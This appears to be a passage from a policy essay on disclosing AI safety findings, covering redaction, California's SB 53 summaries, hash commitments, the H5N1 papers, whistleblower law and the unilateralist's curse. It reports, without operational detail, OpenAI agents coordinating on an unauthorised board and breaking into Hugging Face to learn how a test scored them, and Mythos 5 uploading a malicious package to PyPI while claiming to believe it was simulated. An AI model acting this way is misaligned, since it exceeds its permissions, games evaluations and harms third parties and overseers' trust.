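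A reviewer may also have to withhold information from the public. In 2025, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of basic assurances. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it removed details of a similar checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato, who listed these cuts for METR in an online comment, said they had not affected its conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that no company's redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Such an assurance takes one sentence and reveals nothing hazardous, so any reviewer could include one.

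All these reviews depended on the company's invitation. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. It did not request a review of the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic redacted one incident completely, according to The Next Web.

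The public knows something about that incident only because Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review rated the incident among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. It argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but left the incident out. Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, because Anthropic made it, and it finished the review in 24 minutes. Thezvi points out that the report described only a "representative sample" of the company's failures, so readers cannot tell how bad the others were.

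METR's reviews concerned sabotage, so cuts to a report on biological risk would need reviewers with different expertise.

### California's annual summaries

A regulator can also publish facts about many reports at once without naming anyone. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both reports go to the Legislature and the Governor and must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must also protect employees' confidentiality.

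The tester's finding is not an incident under SB 53, so it would not appear in the first of these reports. If she wrote to the Attorney General, it could appear in the second, perhaps as one of a few employee warnings about biological risk.

Aggregation conceals identities less well in a small group, and very few companies train the most capable models. Suppose that six do, and that the state reports one incident in which a model deceived its developer. A reader who knew nothing else would have a one-in-six chance of guessing the company. If the report added that the incident happened in spring during internal use, and only two of the six were trying out new models then, the chance would be one in two. Competitors also know which incidents they submitted themselves, so if the state reported two incidents, a company that had submitted one would know that the other was probably a rival's.

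The same problem could expose the tester. If her managers read that one employee had warned about a biology test, they would know that somebody had gone to the Attorney General, and few people could have done so. Statistical agencies often handle small groups by withholding any count below five or ten. California could do this too, but in some years that might leave nothing to publish.

Officials could make the summaries more useful by describing causes instead of counting cases. For example, a summary could advise developers to check that their filters also cover contractors' accounts, which would identify nobody if several companies use contractors. The office could also hold back the details of a rare type of incident until it had several years of reports to combine.

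Critics object to the anonymity. CalMatters points out that the report will not tell the public which models pose a threat, so a hospital choosing between two AI systems could not use it to avoid the worse one. Journalists cannot get this information through a records request either, because the law exempts the incident reports. The Legislature and the Governor may see more, but CalMatters notes that even their copies may have passages removed to protect what companies call trade secrets. The criticism is hardest to answer once a developer has repaired a model, because naming it would then give attackers little help and anonymity would mainly protect the company's reputation.

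### Delayed publication

Some facts are dangerous only for a time. The tester's company could say nothing before its planned release date. After the repair, it could disclose that a test had led it to strengthen the model's biological safeguards, and a year later it could publish the scores. Before each disclosure, it would have to decide whether attackers could still use the new details, and the exact prompts and answers might never be safe to publish.

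A delay works only while other people can't produce the same thing. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. It planned to release the model in stages, holding back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe recount how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. One of the students pointed out that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this comparison assumes the problem can be fixed quickly. There was no quick way to teach readers to recognise machine-written news.

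A delay also needs an end date and someone who can enforce it. Otherwise, the material can stay secret indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should. The company could set the date when it first withholds the material, and a regulator could require a new reason for each extension. Even a short delay is a drawback when the technology changes quickly. Anthropic's report published on 14 August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. Thezvi remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

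### How a hash commitment works

With a hash commitment, the public doesn't have to trust the company not to secretly rewrite the document during a delay. The commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the document produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code or to recover an unknown document from its code.

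The company would take these steps:

1. It finishes the document, D, and generates a long random number, r.
2. It joins the two and computes the code c = H(r, D), where H is the hash function.
3. It publishes c in a place that records the date and that the company can't alter later, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register.
4. It stores D and r securely.
5. When the delay ends, it releases both. Anyone can compute the code again and compare it with c.

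The random number r prevents anyone from working out the report by guessing. Suppose a journalist knows the wording of the company's standard report and lacks only the score, a whole number from 0 to 100. If the code were computed without r, she could compute the code for all 101 possible reports and see which one matched. If r is 256 bits long, she would also have to guess r, which has about 10^77 possible values.

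A match proves that the document existed, in exactly this form, by the time the company published the code. It doesn't prove that the document is true, since a false report also produces a code, or that it was the only one. A company could describe the model as dangerous in one report and safe in another, commit to both in January, and reveal whichever looked better in December. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only one numbered commitment for each report and keeping a public list of the commitments.

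A commitment also proves nothing until somebody checks the document against it. If the company never releases the document, the public has only 64 meaningless characters. A government biologist could check the match in private and announce the result, which would suit transcripts that must stay secret permanently. If a report mixes harmless and hazardous passages, the company could compute a separate code for each passage, each with its own random number. It could then release the harmless ones and prove that they came from the original without revealing the rest.

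SB 53 does not require any of this for the texts that developers keep for five years. If it did, the Attorney General could confirm in the fourth year that the text in the company's files was the one the company had originally redacted.

### The bird-flu papers

Redaction works badly if nobody has arranged who may read the removed text, as the dispute over two papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus showed. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier's laboratory had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

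In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists who monitor flu in birds had a good reason to want those details, because they hoped to look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses. The editor of *Science* therefore said that the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government wrote a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

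No such system existed, and building one proved difficult. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and who would answer for a leak. Export-control laws restricted what researchers could send abroad, and public-records law might have forced an American agency to release a document it held. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could set up a workable system quickly. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

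At the end of March, the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The papers appeared in May and June. The board changed its advice partly because the revised papers explained the results more clearly, including the fact that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and partly because it had heard new evidence about the benefits and risks. It also had no way to share the details selectively, so it had to either give them to everyone or deny them to the people monitoring the virus.

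The scientists who found the gap in DNA screening avoided this choice. Before publishing, they arranged for an outside body to hold their sensitive data. A regulator that expects findings like the tester's could also choose a custodian and set the access rules in advance.

### Reports on the Hugging Face attack

An attack on a real company is harder to keep secret than a test result. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered a break-in a few days earlier. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The public already knew of the attack by then, so OpenAI could only choose whether to disclose its part in it.

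On 26 August, OpenAI and METR each published a report. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own account, including when it identified its agents as the likely attackers and moved to contain them. METR's *Brief independent investigation* focuses on what the agents did and why. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test scored them, not stealing the answers.

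The second report matters because OpenAI had an obvious interest in how people understood the agents' motive. Agents that attack a company to learn how a test works raise different worries from agents that simply cheat, and readers would have had less reason to believe either explanation from OpenAI alone. METR's figures also show how much a report can safely reveal. The public can use the number of agents and messages to judge how badly the isolation failed, but those figures would not help anyone break into a company.

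The incidents Anthropic found in its own records led to a dispute over how much more the public should see. In an August 2026 letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked the company to release its logs publicly (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, the office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions. The company had not said which models and what period the 141,006 runs covered, or confirmed that the three incidents were the only ones. Answering these questions would give an attacker almost no help. In the same letter, the office also asked for the instructions the models received and the reasoning they produced, which could contain hazardous detail and would need closer review before release.

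Anthropic published a transcript of the incident that worried it most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic thought the model's actions were consistent with knowing that the internet was real. Other researchers can test that interpretation against the transcript.

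The tester's company could not safely publish her transcripts in the same way, because they contain answers that a reader could still use. The PyPI transcript records an attack that had already happened.

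## When the confidential route fails

Suppose the tester has followed the procedures by telling her manager about the finding and sending California's Attorney General a summary without operational detail. Four weeks later she has heard nothing from either, and the company plans to release the model in two weeks. She has to decide whether to tell anyone else, and whether that could include the public.

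### Five ways a channel can fail

A confidential channel can fail because nobody answers, the recipient lacks the power to act or the expertise to understand the report, the recipient would rather keep the matter quiet, or the employer punishes the person who made the report.

Barton-Cooper's warning to xAI brought only an automated reply. Even a friendly answer may lead to little change. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, relays the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" in 2023. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. However, Kokotajlo's concern was the company's priorities, not a particular test result. Silence doesn't always mean inaction, because the Attorney General's office may be consulting a biologist in confidence.

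Some officials could believe the tester's report and still be unable to stop the release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 presidential order that lets developers voluntarily show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. A bill introduced in November would require developers to submit such models to the National Security Agency and, generally, to follow the agency's recommendations before release. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

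Ganz and Koch want the offices that receive reports to have both expertise and power, but they cite no case of an AI warning that failed because an office lacked either. The concern is based on how the offices are set up. Such failures would be hard to find, since an office has little reason to announce that it set aside a report it couldn't understand.

It is easier to show that a recipient has an interest in silence than that they suppressed a report. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's internal channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. This conflict of interest doesn't show that the lawyers suppressed anything. The complaint about Gabbard comes closer to a documented case, because it was held up for months awaiting guidance from her own office, although the reasons for the delay are disputed.

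### The OpenAI dismissals

The best-documented recent allegation of retaliation is disputed. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company accused them of repeatedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

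Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its models. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. OpenAI said it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

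Outsiders can't settle this, because the evidence concerns information that OpenAI wants to keep secret. If the researchers revealed secret designs, the company had an ordinary reason to dismiss them. Even so, the dismissals may deter others. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

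These disputes involve outside evaluators such as METR. California's whistleblower law, Section 1107.1, protects reports to certain officials and colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. An employee who works with evaluators therefore depends on her company's rules about what she may tell them, and Korbak wants companies to make those rules clear.

### When European law protects going public

The EU Whistleblower Directive lets a person go public and keep her protection in limited circumstances. Article 15, in the chapter on *Public Disclosures*, requires one of the following:

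- She has already reported to an official channel, whether or not she tried her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to officials would bring retaliation or stand little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy evidence or an authority is colluding with the company.

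The time limit is the Directive's deadline for feedback, usually three months, though the AI Office allows itself six in exceptional cases. If the tester worked in Dublin and waited three months, the model would have been on sale for about seven weeks. She would do better to rely on imminent danger, which requires no earlier report and no waiting. Her case would be strongest if the company planned to publish the model's weights, because it could not recall downloaded copies. If the model ran only on the company's computers, the company could withdraw it, and a court might doubt that the damage was irreversible.

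A report to an authority without power or expertise might also have little chance of success. But the tester would take a risk by relying on that alone, because the examples in Article 15 involve hidden evidence or implicated officials. She would still need to show a breach of EU law.

The Directive's rule on secrets also applies to public disclosures, so she could reveal only what she reasonably thought necessary to expose the breach. That would be unlikely to include the transcripts. Article 15 allows separate national rules that protect people who go directly to the press.

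### The press under American law

In California, the tester would have no comparable protection for talking to a newspaper. Section 1107.1 doesn't list journalists among the protected recipients, and the federal immunity for trade secrets covers only confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. Ganz and Koch overstate the point when they call protected public disclosure "unprecedented in the US". In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. But MacLean worked for the government, and as Sayidali and colleagues point out, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover private-sector employees.

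An AI worker might instead rely on law made by judges. LawAI explains that state courts typically stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy. Firing someone over a warning that protects public safety might count. But the rules vary by state, and even a lawyer often can't predict whether they will apply, so the tester might learn whether she was protected only after losing her job.

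Senator Grassley's bill would not fill this gap, because it does not name the press as a recipient. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Ganz and Koch do not list the public as an ordinary recipient, but they say an excellent law would protect public disclosure at least when the danger to health and safety is imminent and material.

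### The Right to Warn letter

AI workers had asked companies to provide such protection themselves. The "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024 had 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that staff had already earned.
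2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

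The signatories attached conditions to the fourth principle. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wrote, staff should remain free to go to the public. This gives companies a reason to build a good channel, because public disclosure would then be a last resort. But the letter does not define "adequate" or say who decides that a process has failed. It also does not mention operational detail, though a ban on unnecessary disclosure would exclude most of it.

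OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. The statement did not accept the four principles. Google and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Engadget.

OpenAI had already made one concession before the letter. It had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The coverage was about contracts and contained nothing that would help an attacker. In InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Jacob Hilton, another signatory of the letter, welcomed the change but said employees could still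 fear being fired and sued.

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific protections, and later reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and the EU has opened an official channel. The OpenAI dismissals have left the most doubt about the letter's third recipient, an independent organisation with expertise.

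### The unilateralist's curse

Even a well-meaning employee may be wrong to go public, and the risk that someone will make this mistake grows with the number of people who could. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups whose members all want what is best for the public and can each take some action alone. Some members will overestimate the action's benefits and others will underestimate them, so whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic member's estimate.

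Suppose ten people know a hazardous detail that should stay secret, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. The same formula applies to leaks, but here nobody is careless or malicious.

By the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong, but its decision overrode the choices of all four governments.

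One remedy is for each person to require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold in a simple model where the true benefit and people's errors vary by the same typical amount. If two people are able to act, each should do so only if the benefit seems to be more than about half that amount. With four people, the threshold rises to the full amount. Few people could calculate the threshold for a real disclosure. The tester could more easily ask whether most people who know about her finding would want her to publish it.

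Colleagues' opinions may be a poor guide to whether to disclose something. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against his leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already suppress too much individual action, except in areas that need particular caution, such as weapons technology. The objection therefore supports an employee who reveals that managers ignored her, but gives little support to one who publishes hazardous instructions.

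### The same arithmetic for officials

The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block a warning. Suppose ten officials must all approve a justified warning, and each wrongly objects 10% of the time. The chance that all ten approve is again 35%, so the warning fails about 65% of the time, even if every official is careful and honest. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions.

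Requiring more approvals lowers the chance that a hazardous passage gets out but raises the chance that a necessary warning is blocked. The table compares several ways of deciding, assuming that each person wrongly approves 10% of hazardous passages and wrongly blocks 10% of necessary warnings, independently of the others.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful disclosure goes out | Chance that a justified warning fails |
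|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten people may disclose | 65% | Almost zero |
| Any one of ten people may block | Almost zero | 65% |
| One chosen person | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of three | 3% | 3% |
| A majority of five | 1% | 1% |

A small panel does well because one mistaken member cannot publish or block anything alone. But the calculation overstates this advantage. If all five members rely on the same misleading summary from the company, they may all make the same mistake, and the panel is then little better than one person. Members should examine the evidence separately before they discuss it.

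The panel's membership also matters. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether people affected by the decision should vote along with those able to act. Everyone who has seen the tester's result may work for her company and own its shares, so a vote among them would not meet the assumption that all voters want what is best for the public. The panel should include government biologists and someone with no stake in the release.

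The panel should also decide separately whether to publish the operational detail and whether to publish the warning. Nobody can take back a published method, so it is reasonable to let any panel member block its publication. A statement that a danger exists and that officials have not responded gives an attacker much less, so a majority should be able to approve it. If the panel misses a short deadline, the reporter should be able to take that statement to a second body.

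A comment on another blog post, *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, explains that a second body helps because a veto does less harm when someone else can act anyway. If two independent routes each wrongly block 65% of justified warnings, both will block the same warning about 42% of the time.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The channel's staff would have to resolve concerns, not just record them, and a surrogate would argue the dissenter's case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. The paper also describes CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence. According to a 1979 account, any government official could write a message, and only the National Security Agency decided whether to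 send it on. In CRITIC's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

### A warning without operational detail

No such panel exists for the tester. With two weeks left, she should first try another protected recipient, such as a federal agency with biologists. If that fails too, she could publish a statement like this:

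"On 2 March I told my employer that an unreleased AI model may pose a serious danger to the public, and on 3 March I told a state authority. Neither has told me that it has taken any action, and the company plans to release the model on 13 April."

The statement leaves out the hazardous step, the scores and the test method, and doesn't mention biology. Legislators and journalists can still learn from it whom to question and by when. She should say that she has had no reply, not that officials ignored her, because they may be working on the case without telling her.

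The statement is still an attention hazard, since anyone who knows where she works can guess which model she means. Publishing it before the release is less dangerous than publishing it once the model is out, because a malicious reader can't yet try the model himself. In California she could also lose her job over the statement, so she should see a lawyer first.

### Can anyone check it?

A reader can't tell this statement from one by a mistaken or resentful employee. The company could say it had investigated and found nothing, and she could not answer without revealing the evidence. If such warnings became common and many proved false, people would stop listening.

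Part of the statement can be checked without any hazardous information. The Attorney General's office could confirm that it received a report on 3 March, and the company could be asked whether it had changed its release plans. A hash commitment could later show that the tester had not rewritten her account. These checks would show whether and when somebody had reported a concern, though they would not prove that the model is dangerous.

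To judge whether the danger is real, the public could rely on a named expert who has seen the evidence. A government biologist could say, "I have read the transcripts, and I think the release should wait." That would reveal no more than the tester's statement, and the biologist would put her reputation behind it. A single expert can be wrong, so two or three who had read the transcripts separately would be more convincing.

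The tester can't safely send the transcripts to an independent expert, and outside evaluators usually see only what a company allows. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to share certain categories of information, such as the design of its models. Hindustan Times reports that when OpenAI ran a trial with evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill on compulsory reviews, argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

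A legislature could make more progress by hearing the tester, the company and the regulator in a closed session. With a biologist advising them, members could question all three about the same evidence and then say publicly whether the regulator had dealt with the warning. They would not have to publish the transcripts or keep copies. The congressional leaders who read the Gabbard complaint took a similar precaution by handing it back.

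Legislators have their own interests, and a committee might split along party lines over whether the danger was real. After the OpenAI dismissals, Representative Greg Casar said he would send the company a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. A company can ignore a letter from one member, but a committee can compel it to attend by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats who will lead committees from January have promised to investigate technology companies. Even a willing committee might take longer than two weeks to arrange a hearing, so its first useful step would be to ask the company to postpone the release until members had seen the evidence.
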